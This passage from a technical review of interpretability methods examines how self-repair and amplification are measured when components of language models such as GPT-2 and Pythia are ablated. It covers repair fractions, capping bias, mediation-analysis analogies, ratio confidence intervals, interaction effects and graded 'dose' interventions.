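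Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) investigated such extreme scores in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Their score compares a circuit's effect on a prompt with the full model's effect, and is zero when the two are equal. For GPT-2 small on a grammar task, most prompts with one sentence pattern had low scores, but one scored 20. The worst scores tended to come from prompts where the full model's effect, the denominator, was close to zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts, so a very large score can accompany an unusually small error in the output.

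### What the cap adds

Capping limits how much any one prompt can affect the mean, but prompts with small direct effects can still have a large influence. In the five-prompt example, lowering the fractions 10 and 6 to 1 reduces the mean by 2.80, and raising −0.2 to 0 increases it by 0.04, so the mean falls from 3.38 to 0.62. Prompts 4 and 5 still supply 0.40 of that 0.62, though they account for only about 1% of the head's direct effect by size.

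The cap also adds a bias of its own, because it turns amplification into zero repair while leaving partial repair as it is. Positive and negative values can then no longer cancel. Suppose the repair averages zero on every prompt but scatters around it normally with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. The capped mean should be zero, but it depends on the direct effect:

| Direct effect D | True average repair | Expected capped mean |
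|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 32% |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 50% |

When D is close to zero, nearly every fraction is far above 1 or far below 0, so about half of the capped values are 1 and the rest are 0. A head with no repair on average can therefore have a figure of about 30% if the scatter is as large as its direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda's 30% isn't necessarily an artefact of this bias. For head 11.2, the scale shrank on more than 90% of the selected tokens, so its LayerNorm repair is mostly positive and doesn't average zero. Selecting tokens with large direct effects also reduces the bias. But the bias is probably larger for weak heads, whose top 2% of tokens may still have small direct effects, so comparing heads or layers by their capped averages is risky.

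The cap can also bias the result downward. If a model overcorrected with a fraction of 2 on every prompt, the capped mean would be 1, the same as for exact repair.

Different caps can lead to opposite conclusions about the same prompts. *Query Circuits* (2025), a paper on explaining a model's answer to a single prompt, scores a circuit by how far its performance deviates from the full model's in either direction, and caps the deviation at 1. The same approach applied to repair would give the score 1 − min(|T / D|, 1), so both overcorrection and a remaining loss would reduce the score. The five prompts would then score 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, averaging 0.22. Rushing and Nanda's method counts prompts 4 and 5 as complete repair, while this one would count them as no repair.

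Trimming removes the most extreme values before averaging. In simulations with normally distributed numerators and denominators, Franz found that trimming the ratios made their average much less variable but did not correct its bias.

### The same fraction in mediation analysis

Researchers in medicine and psychology have faced this problem for decades in mediation analysis, which studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a therapy might reduce depression both directly and by improving sleep. The total effect is the sum of the direct effect and the indirect effect through sleep. In an ablation, the later components and the normalization scale are the intermediate variables, and the indirect effect is T − D, or −R.

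Two common fractions are

proportion mediated = indirect effect / total effect

ratio mediated = indirect effect / direct effect

The repair fraction is therefore the ratio mediated with its sign reversed. For the head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.2, the indirect effect is −0.3, the ratio mediated is −0.6 and the proportion mediated is −1.5. A proportion of minus 150% is hard to interpret, and results like this occur whenever the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, as they do in every case of self-repair. Statisticians call this inconsistent mediation.

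*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, advises against reporting the proportion mediated when the effects have different signs. It adds that even when the signs agree, a large proportion can mislead if the underlying effects are too small to matter. *manymome*, a software package for mediation analysis, calculates the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign, so it would not calculate one for self-repair. Dividing by the direct effect makes the repair fraction easier to interpret when signs differ, but the fraction is still unstable when the direct effect is small.

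Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues tested both fractions in simulations with known true values (*Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, 2017). They varied the effect sizes and the sample size, from 10 to 1,000 people, and repeated each combination 1,000 times. With fewer than 500 people, both fractions were often biased by more than 5% of their true value. When the direct effect was zero or small, this bias persisted even in samples of 500 and 1,000. The 95% intervals did not consistently narrow as the sample grew, and for the ratio mediated some were more than 2,000 units wide. Measures that divided the indirect effect by the spread of the outcome, which isn't close to zero, performed much better.

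Medical trials use a fraction with the same algebraic form as the repair fraction to judge whether an early marker, such as a blood test, captures a treatment's effect on a later outcome. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* defines it as 1 − (residual effect / total effect), where the residual effect is what remains after accounting for the marker. The fraction is undefined when the total effect is zero. According to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a version that Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1992 can exceed 1 and has wide confidence intervals unless the treatment effect is more than four times its standard error.

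A clinical study usually calculates one fraction from averages over all its participants. The closest equivalent in an ablation study is the ratio of means over prompts. Adding prompts makes this ratio more reliable because it reduces the uncertainty in the average direct effect. It doesn't help the mean of ratios in the same way, because any new prompt could have a direct effect close to zero. Once the replacement is fixed, the researcher can calculate D and T exactly on each prompt, so a fraction of 10 is the true value for that prompt, not a measurement error.

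### Confidence intervals for a ratio

A ratio of means is still an estimate, because another set of prompts would give a different result. Franz recommends a method that Fieller developed in 1940, which avoids working with the ratio directly. For each candidate value ρ, the researcher asks whether the data are compatible with R being ρ times D on average. For paired data, this is an ordinary test of whether the mean of R − ρD differs from zero:

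t = (R̄ − ρD̄) / standard error of the mean of (R − ρD)

Here R̄ and D̄ are the averages over prompts. The 95% confidence set contains every ρ that the test doesn't reject at the 5% level.

For the five prompts, the average direct effect is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.37. That is 1.9 standard errors above zero, but with five observations it would have to be 2.8 to be significant. The prompts therefore don't rule out an average direct effect of zero, in which case the repair fraction could be anything. The confidence set accurately reflects this by including every number. With 100 prompts in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.41 to 0.54.

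The bootstrap is a common alternative. The researcher resamples the prompts with replacement thousands of times, keeping each prompt's R and D together, and calculates the ratio of means for each sample. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these ratios. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020) describes both this method and Fieller's for comparing the speed of two computer systems.

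The ordinary bootstrap always gives a finite interval, which is a disadvantage when the denominator is uncertain. About 1% of the samples drawn from the five prompts would contain only prompts 4 and 5, and their ratios would range from −2 to 18. A 95% interval would exclude them all, because it discards 2.5% of the samples at each end. Franz cites a mathematical result that any method which can't produce an infinite interval may fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. He also describes a bootstrap by Hwang that avoids this by resampling the test statistic in Fieller's method instead of the ratio.

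These complications matter less when the average direct effect is clearly different from zero. Franz's simulations suggest that the ordinary bootstrap works well if the standard error of the average denominator is less than a third of that average. The standard error is 53% of the average for the five prompts and about 11% for the 100. Data on tens of thousands of selected tokens would normally meet this condition easily. They might not for a head that helps on some tokens and hurts on others, because its average direct effect could be close to zero even if its individual effects are strong.

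Applied studies have run into the same instability. *The effect of low childhood income on self-harm in young adulthood* found that the percentage mediated was unstable when calculated within each bootstrap sample. The study averaged the indirect and total effects over all the samples before dividing, and Fieller's method gave a very similar interval. In *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures*, a 2026 study that includes data on liver health, the estimated proportion mediated for one enzyme was 38%, with an interval from −66% to 77%. The separate estimates of the indirect and total effects were −0.0033 and −0.0019, and dividing the first by the second gives 174%.

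An interval can be narrow even when the summary doesn't suit the question. For the 100 prompts, a standard interval around the mean of ratios would be about 2.6 to 4.2, which doesn't overlap with the interval for the ratio of means, a different quantity. Intervals can also be too narrow if a researcher treats every token as an independent observation. Neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so a bootstrap on ordinary text should resample whole documents, and one on the indirect object task should allow for prompts that share a template.

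## Early layers and S-inhibition heads: total effect larger than direct effect

Amplification, where a component's total effect is larger than its direct effect, occurs mostly in components whose output later ones use. For example, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers in Chinchilla 7B had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Rushing and Nanda found something similar for single heads in several models. In their plot of average self-repair against depth, they label the early layers "Early-Layer Breakage" and the later ones "Self-Repairing Behavior".

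### Heads that steer other heads

The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small, which steer the name movers' attention away from "John", are a good example because researchers know which later heads use their output. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ablated each of the model's 144 heads in turn on 1,000 indirect object prompts. They replaced the head's output with the output it gave on a prompt with three unrelated names. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 lowered the logit difference by 1.21, the most of any head. Removing name mover 9.9, which writes the answer itself, lowered it by only 0.29.

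A small calculation shows how steering can make a head's total effect larger than its direct effect. Suppose a name mover's contribution, in logits, is 2.5 times the difference between its attention to "Mary" and its attention to "John". In the ordinary run it gives "Mary" 60% of its attention and "John" 10%, so it contributes 1.25 logits. An earlier head steers it and adds 0.05 logits directly. Without the earlier head, the name mover's attention shifts to 42% and 30%, and its contribution falls to 0.30 logits. The earlier head therefore has a direct effect of 0.05 logits but a total effect of 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.0 logit, because removing it also lowers the name mover's contribution by 0.95.

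McGrath and colleagues say more generally that components inside a circuit have large indirect effects, while those at its end have large direct effects. Head 5.5 passes information about the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads and is even further from the output than they are. It had the second-largest total effect of all the heads, at 1.08 logits.

Amplification can occur because later components become harmful, as well as because they lose input. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the known circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads. The heads outside the circuit normally help, since removing them from the intact model lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, their net effect favors the wrong name, and removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08. Rushing and Nanda warn that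 ablations can create combinations of activations that no input would produce, and that models may respond to them erratically.

### A small direct effect in each measure

For the head in the example, with D = 0.05 and T = 1.0, the usual measures give very different impressions:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Self-repair, D − T | −0.95 logits |
| Repair fraction, 1 − T / D | −19 |
| Repair fraction capped between 0 and 1 | 0 |
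| Surviving margin, if the margin was 3.56 | 72% |
| Share of the total effect that passes through later components, (T − D) / T | 95% |

The value of −19 means that later components' contributions fell by 19 times the head's direct effect. This value is unstable because the direct effect is tiny. If D were −0.05, the value would be +21, which counts as extreme overcorrection, even though the head's effect on the name mover would be nearly the same. The cap removes these extremes, but it gives this head the same score as one that no later component responds to.

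One such head can also dominate an average over heads. If the model completely repairs 19 other heads, including the steering head lowers the mean fraction from 1 to 0.

A researcher who looks only at the slope of a regression can miss amplification. If the later components lose 0.95 logits on every prompt, whatever the direct effect D, the line relating compensation to D has a slope of 0 and an intercept of −0.95. This is a particular risk for early layers, where McGrath and colleagues found that direct and compensatory effects were poorly correlated.

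### Breakage, negative repair and indirect effects

Rushing and Nanda's full term for amplification of a positive direct effect is "downstream breakage", because they think of later components as performing worse after the ablation. Gupta and colleagues let "repair" take negative values, which they describe as harm beyond the removed direct contribution. "Breakage" suits the heads that start pushing toward the wrong name. It is less suitable for a name mover that has lost the signal that steers its attention, because that head still copies whatever it attends to.

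"Amplification" describes the size of the effect without implying a malfunction, but other papers use "amplify" in different senses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that the rest of the model amplifies a component when a certain interaction term, which differs from T − D, is positive. Rushing and Nanda say that LayerNorm amplifies the logits that remain after an ablation, which is a form of repair.

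The names reflect a disagreement about whether negative values belong on the same scale as repair. Rushing and Nanda don't count these cases as repair. Gupta and colleagues include them on that scale because the responses of different components add up to D − T only if the harmful ones keep their negative signs. For example, when Gupta and colleagues zeroed about 140 or more retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the normalization term turned slightly negative and added to the damage.

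The objection to a single scale is that a negative D − T often measures a component's ordinary indirect effect, which existed before the ablation, rather than failed self-repair. D − T compares the actual result with a hypothetical run in which every later component writes its normal output. This is a natural baseline for a late head. For an early layer, it assumes that later layers produce their usual output without the information they need. The shortfall from this baseline is the layer's ordinary indirect effect with its sign reversed.

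Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses of the number. Sums and averages should include the negative values, since discarding them would overstate repair. But a repair fraction of −19 poorly describes what an S-inhibition head does. Saying that 95% of the head's total effect passes through later components is more informative.

The measure is also restricted to the repair of direct effects, which Rushing and Nanda acknowledge as a strong limitation of their work. A model could replace a lost steering signal with a similar one from another head, and D − T would still be negative if the replacement were incomplete. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that models don't seem to repair induction heads or previous-token heads, both of which mainly supply input to other heads.

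However, at least one early layer seems to have a partial backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences that give the year an event began and stop partway through the year it ended, so the correct completion is a later year. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered their measure of the model's preference for later years by 0.374 logits, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops. The two layers therefore partly compensate for each other, and the total effect of either one understates how much the model depends on the pair.

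### Repair and amplification in the same ablation

Later components can respond to one ablation in opposite ways. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 logits. When a researcher removes it, one later head loses its input and contributes 0.4 less, while a backup contributes 0.4 more. The total effect is 0.5 and D − T is zero, as if nothing downstream had responded.

Head 8.6 shows the two responses in a real model. It steers the name movers, so removing it weakens their support for "Mary", but it also weakens the suppression by negative head 10.7. Ablating 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 once 8.6 is gone. Removing 8.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21 in the intact model. Because the effect of a joint ablation doesn't depend on the order, removing 8.6 would lower it by about 1.84 if 10.7 were already missing. The weaker suppression therefore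 offsets about 0.63 logits of the damage.

Gupta and colleagues provide evidence of a larger hidden response in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They ablated retrieval heads with a direct effect of 0.888 logits, and the output fell by 0.476. This looks like ordinary partial repair, with a fraction of 0.46. They then repeated the ablation while holding selected components at their ordinary outputs:

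| Components that could not respond | Total effect T | D − T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.476 | 0.412 |
| 19 backup heads | 1.316 | −0.428 |
| The backup heads and two copy-suppression heads | 1.770 | −0.882 |

With both groups held fixed, the ablation's total effect was about twice its direct effect, so the rest of the model was adding to the damage. This amplification may not have been equally strong in the unrestricted run, because later components may also react to the frozen heads. The researchers also chose the backup heads for their positive responses, which leaves the heads with negative responses free to act. Still, it would be wrong to conclude from the original 0.412 that the model responded only by repairing. The total effect with both groups held fixed also exceeded the direct effect in three of the other five Pythia models, though by much less.

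The same cancellation might explain why repair seems weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues needed one head to cover 90% of the positive response from attention heads in the 1-billion-parameter model, but 34 in the 12-billion-parameter model. They suggest that a response spread over more heads may include more opposing changes, which would shrink the net total, but they haven't tested this.

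Repair near zero is especially hard to interpret after a large ablation. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed half of the eligible attention heads at random, the average repair varied around zero across the Pythia models. Losing so much of their input almost certainly changed the remaining components' outputs, so it is more likely that these changes offset each other than that the components didn't respond.

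For Pythia 410M, Gupta and colleagues report the positive changes alongside the net response, but opposing changes inside a single component stay hidden. For example, a backup head may show no change if it loses part of its input but attends more to the right name. Ahmad and colleagues work at a finer level, with neurons and other single directions, and separate units that oppose the removed signal from "relays", which pass it on.

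### Interaction effects in activation patching

Vaidyanathan and colleagues study the same problem by looking at how a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. They use activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run into another. Suppose a is a clean prompt and a′ is a prompt with three unrelated names. Y(p, q) is the logit difference when the model runs on prompt p but the chosen head's output comes from prompt q. Since p and q can each be a or a′, four runs cover every combination.

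Ablation starts from the clean prompt and replaces the head's output, which gives the total effect:

T = Y(a, a) − Y(a, a′)

Patching in the other direction starts from the three-name prompt and inserts the head's clean output. The result is the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(a′, a) − Y(a′, a′)

If the head contributed the same amount whatever the other components were doing, these two numbers would be equal. The difference between them is the interaction:

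INT = Y(a, a) − Y(a′, a) − Y(a, a′) + Y(a′, a′)

Ablation-style patching therefore measures PIE + INT, although researchers often treat the result as the contribution of the head alone. The paper calls this sum the natural indirect effect and reserves "total effect" for the result of changing the whole prompt, Y(a, a) − Y(a′, a′). Here are its results for four heads:

| Head | PIE | INT | T |
|---|---|---|---|
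| 9.9, name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6, name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 8.6, S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 10.7, negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Inserting the clean output of name mover 9.9 into the three-name prompt raises the logit difference by 2.6, because this output directly favours "Mary". In the clean prompt, the rest of the model can replace most of that contribution. Inserting the clean output of head 8.6 into the three-name prompt has almost no effect, but removing it from the clean prompt lowers the logit difference a lot. This fits a steering head, because the three-name prompt uses different names and the later heads have no "Mary" to copy.

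Each measure therefore misses important heads. Head 9.9 ranks first of 144 by PIE but twelfth by T, and head 8.6 ranks first by T but 133rd by PIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the full rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated:

| Task | Model | Correlation between rankings by T and PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between subject and verb | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
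| Indirect object, with the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, with three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, with three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings agree best when the two prompts are nearly the same. The paper explains this with a formula for the size of the interaction:

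INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that reaches the residual stream without passing through the head. H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that stream, so it measures how nonlinear the later computation is. The interaction is zero if either change is zero. It is also zero if the later computation is linear (apart from a constant) between the four runs, however different the prompts are.

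### Why the interaction is not D − T

A negative interaction looks like repair and a positive one looks like amplification, but neither has to match D − T. The direct effect keeps later components at their ordinary outputs, while the pure indirect effect lets them respond in a different prompt. Since T equals both D − R and PIE + INT,

INT = (D − PIE) − R

The interaction is the self-repair with its sign reversed only if D and PIE happen to be equal. Four simple circuits show how they can come apart. In each one, the early head's output is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the other, and the normalization scale is fixed:

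| Later component | D | T | R | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts whatever the head writes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes over on the clean prompt if the head is missing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Always turns the head's signal into 1 logit | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does so only on the clean prompt | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The circuit that erases the head's output and the one with a true backup both have a repair of 1, but only the backup has an interaction, because erasure is a linear response. Likewise, a later component that always passes on the head's signal amplifies the head's effect without any interaction. In these circuits, the four runs can separate mechanisms that D and T alone can't.

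In real heads, a negative interaction doesn't identify a backup. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 are known backups with negative interactions, but removing the name movers hardly changed the total effect of ablating them. Head 10.2 has an interaction of only −0.07, but its total effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 logits when the name movers were removed. The interaction in the formula describes a head's relationship with the rest of the model as a whole, so testing whether one group of heads backs up another still requires ablating both.

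### Entropy neurons: a late-layer case

Some components with a small direct effect and a large total effect are in late layers. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the final MLP layer, which has no later head or MLP to influence. These neurons act largely through the normalization scale. They have unusually large output weights, but they write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional residual stream.

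Writing in these directions increases the norm of the residual stream without favouring any token, so the final normalization shrinks all the logits together. This lowers the model's confidence, usually without changing its top prediction. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in models from five families, including a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. When a text repeats itself, the neurons lower the model's confidence in the continuation, which limits the loss if the continuation is wrong.

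To measure this, the researchers set each neuron to its average value on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the normalization scale free to change and once with the scale frozen. The average absolute changes in the model's loss are their total effect TE and direct effect DE. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two were about the same. For six entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Stolfo and colleagues summarize this as

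share that depends on normalization = 1 − DE / TE

Like the 95% for the steering head, this share is divided by the total effect, so it stays stable for the same components that make the repair fraction erratic. The researchers used a share instead of a simple difference because the difference can be larger for a neuron that works less through normalization. For example, a neuron with a direct effect of 2.0 and a total effect of 2.3 has a larger difference (0.3) than one with effects of 0.02 and 0.20 (0.18), but the shares are 13% and 90%, and only the second neuron works mainly through normalization.

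Because this share uses absolute values, it can't show whether normalization helps or hurts the prediction. Neurons that lower confidence increase the loss when the model is right and reduce it when the model is wrong, so signed effects could cancel over many tokens.

Signed logits create a different problem for these neurons, because the label depends on the sign of a negligible direct effect. If removing a neuron raises a logit by 0.2 through rescaling, the result counts as overcorrection when the neuron's direct effect is 0.01 but as amplification when it is −0.01.

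*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports the normalization explanation. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest neurons of this kind changed the entropy of the predictions, a measure of the model's uncertainty, by a much larger percentage than the loss. The ablation brought the entropy to about 2.785, the same as in a version without LayerNorm. The two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, so losing the use of these neurons doesn't fully explain why models without LayerNorm are overconfident.

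## True-or-false judgements in four models: repair as a slope over graded interventions

To test whether later components switch on or respond in proportion to the damage, Ahmad and colleagues altered the same component by several amounts on the same prompts and measured how the later components' contributions changed. A single ablation can't distinguish these two possibilities. McGrath and colleagues' regression slope can't either, because it compares different prompts.

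The researchers used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each prompt, they asked the model whether a factual statement was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner with the same wording except for the asserted fact. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one.

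One neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models carry much of the signal for the verdict. The researchers call these neurons the core. Swapping the core's values between the true and the false statement lowered the margin by 53% to 57%, although on average the margin still favoured the right verdict. Swapping reverses the core's signal, so if the models respond roughly linearly, removing the signal would lower the margin by only about half as much.

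### From the ordinary signal to the opposite one

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint m is 2, and the contrast Δ, the partner's value minus the prompt's own, is −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one. The researchers set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ / 2) · Δ

where the dose λ is the share of the ordinary signal that remains. Every pair has its own midpoint and contrast, but a given dose always means the same share of the pair's signal.

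| Dose λ | Activation on the true statement | Activation on the false statement | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | 1 | Ordinary |
| +½ | 2.5 | 1.5 | Halved |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | Removed |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | Reversed |
| −3 | −1 | 5 | Reversed and tripled |

Between +1 and −1, the activation stays within the range that the two statements produce. The researchers also tested −3, −5 and −7 to see what happens outside it.

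### Measuring a later unit inside the altered run

The researchers then measured the contributions of later units, each of which is a neuron or a single direction in the output of a head or MLP layer. They ran the model with the core at a chosen dose and recorded the margin. They then ran it again at that dose, replacing the unit's activation with its value from a run on the partner statement, also at that dose. The unit's contribution E is the first margin minus the second, and it is positive if the unit supports the right verdict.

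Components after the unit can respond to the replacement, so E is a total effect. The core has the same altered value in both runs, so the damage it causes by itself cancels out.

One neuron in Gemma promotes the word "wrong". In the ordinary model, replacing its activation raised the margin on true statements by 1.42 logits, so E was −1.42. With the core's signal reversed, the same replacement lowered the margin from 1.55 to 1.08, so E was +0.47. The reversal therefore raised the neuron's contribution by 1.89 logits.

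This rise resembles the compensatory changes in earlier studies. It compares a later unit's effects in two different runs, whereas the self-repair D − T compares two effects of the ablated component. The rises of several units don't add up to D − T, because one unit's total effect may pass through another.

### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues found that for doses between +1 and −1, a unit's contribution is close to a straight line:

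E = own + γλ

The intercept "own" is the unit's contribution at dose 0, when the core doesn't distinguish the two statements. It reflects information about the statement that reaches the unit by other routes. The slope γ measures how much the unit's contribution depends on the core's signal. Removing the signal changes the contribution by −γ, and reversing it changes the contribution by −2γ.

A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, because it passes the core's signal on and contributes less as the signal weakens. Here are the fitted lines for three neurons in Mistral:

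| Neuron | Own | γ | E at dose +1 | E at dose 0 | E at dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, neuron 8773 (counterweight) | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | +0.005 |
| Layer 24, neuron 4907 (counterweight) | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 | +0.188 |
| Layer 24, neuron 5072 (relay) | +0.070 | +0.042 | +0.112 | +0.070 | +0.028 |

Neuron 8773 works against the right verdict in the ordinary run. Removing the core's signal halves this opposition, and reversing the signal ends it. At still more negative doses, the neuron supports the right verdict because it still opposes the core, which is pushing toward the wrong answer.

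Neuron 4907 has almost no effect in the ordinary run but becomes helpful once the core's signal is gone. The fitted line suggests that two influences on this neuron, one from the core and one from elsewhere, cancel in the ordinary run, and that removing the core's signal leaves the other. With only a single ablation, the neuron might look like a dormant backup that switches on. As this neuron shows, the term "counterweight" describes a unit's relation to the core and doesn't imply that the unit lowers the right answer.

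### How well the line fits

The researchers tested 81 units that come after a core neuron. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The 68 units "follow the law" only in the sense that they respond to the core, because this test doesn't check whether the response is a straight line.

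To test whether the response was linear, the researchers fitted each line to the results at doses +1, 0 and −1, with separate intercepts for true and false statements, and used it to predict the results at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance in the results at these two doses. This counts against an abrupt switch in the average response of most units. A slightly curved line predicted the results better, so the response may not be exactly linear, but allowing for the curvature changed the slopes by a median of at most 2.5% in any model.

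However, the results are averages over hundreds of pairs. If a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement, its average response could still be close to a straight line. Ruling this out would require fitting each pair separately.

Beyond dose −1, the core has a stronger opposite signal than the partner statement would give it. In this range the responses level off, and the lines no longer describe them. Of the 53 units whose contribution changed sign at some dose, 32 changed sign only beyond −1.

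The researchers selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the models as a whole. They also studied one task and measured only the token that gives the verdict, so repair during longer answers may follow a different pattern.

Two further results suggest that the slopes reflect the trained model rather than the intervention. The models showed the same kind of response before instruction tuning. Units whose input weights align more closely with the core's output also tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This alignment can't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates about as strongly with the unit's contribution in the ordinary run as with the slope, so the relationship isn't specific to the slope.

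### The name-mover circuit again

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. They made each prompt pair by swapping the two names. Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers, so they can respond to a change in the core. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.886, followed by backup head 11.2, at −0.127. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 had no reliable slope, although Wang and colleagues had classified both as backups. The number of heads with reliable slopes depends on how the researchers choose each head's replacement value. With the method from the true-or-false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

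Negative head 11.10 was the exception to the straight line. Its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. When the researchers included head 10.7 in the core and altered it too, 11.10's response became almost straight, and its slope went from −0.07 to −0.27. Head 10.7 had apparently absorbed much of the change before it reached 11.10. A unit's slope therefore depends on which other components are free to respond.

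The negative slopes fit McDougall and colleagues' account of both groups, in which the name movers restrain the backup heads and the negative heads suppress the name movers' prediction. The slope is negative in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two groups.

### Where ordinary ablations fall on the dose scale

Any replacement value v corresponds to a dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Zero, mean and resample ablation do not let the researcher choose the dose. For the neuron with activations of 3 and 1, zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the ordinary signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 if the mean equals the pair's midpoint, and the dose from resample ablation depends on the other prompt.

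This matters for any repair measured in logits. Suppose that removing a neuron's signal has a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.2, and that the whole model responds in proportion to the change:

| Dose | Direct effect D | Total effect T | Self-repair D − T | Repair fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +½ | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
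| −2 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.6 |

The model is equally good at offsetting damage in every row, but the self-repair varies sixfold. So a larger D − T on one prompt or in one study may only mean that the replacement was further from the ordinary value.

The repair fraction avoids this problem here because the size of the change cancels, but this fails when responses level off. If the model in the example could offset at most 0.6 logits, the fraction at dose −2 would fall to 0.4. An attention head's output is also a vector, so two replacements can change it in different directions, and the model may repair one kind of change better than the other.

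Averaging over matched pairs also helps. Any fixed replacement value has opposite doses on the two statements in a pair, such as −2 and +2, so the average dose is 0. Ahmad and colleagues show that, if the response is linear, the core's influence then cancels from the combined contribution of a later unit. The cancellation fails for individual prompts and for datasets with more true statements than false ones. For ordinary text, it is unclear what the partner prompt should be, so an ablation may have no well-defined dose.

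### Dividing by a small contrast

The dose is itself a ratio, and it has the same weakness as the repair fraction. Take a pair on which the neuron's activations are 2.6 and 2.4, and suppose mean ablation sets both to 2. For the statement with 2.6, the dose is

λ = 2(2.5 − 2) / (−0.2) = −5

This dose is extreme even though the activation has changed by only 0.6. That is only because the neuron's activation barely differs between the two statements. For the pair with activations of 3 and 1, the same replacement changes the first activation by more, 1.0, but has a dose of 0. In the actual data, mean ablation produced doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1.

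A small contrast can also make the slope misleading. If a later unit responds to the core's activation itself, its response per unit of dose is proportional to the contrast. The pair with a contrast of 0.2 would then have a slope one tenth as steep as the pair with a contrast of 2. Multiplying a dose of −5 by an average slope would greatly overestimate the response, even if every unit were linear. For GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues recommend summarizing doses by their median. Reporting the change in activation as well would show which extreme doses are large interventions and which result from a small denominator.

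### A response to damage or opposition already present

If a later unit always subtracts 60% of what a component writes, a direct effect of 0.5 logits comes with a total effect of 0.2 and a self-repair of 0.3, even though the model hasn't restored any part of its ordinary output. Here T is the better measure of the component's effect on the output, which D overstates. As the earlier toy circuits showed, D − T can't distinguish this case from a true backup.

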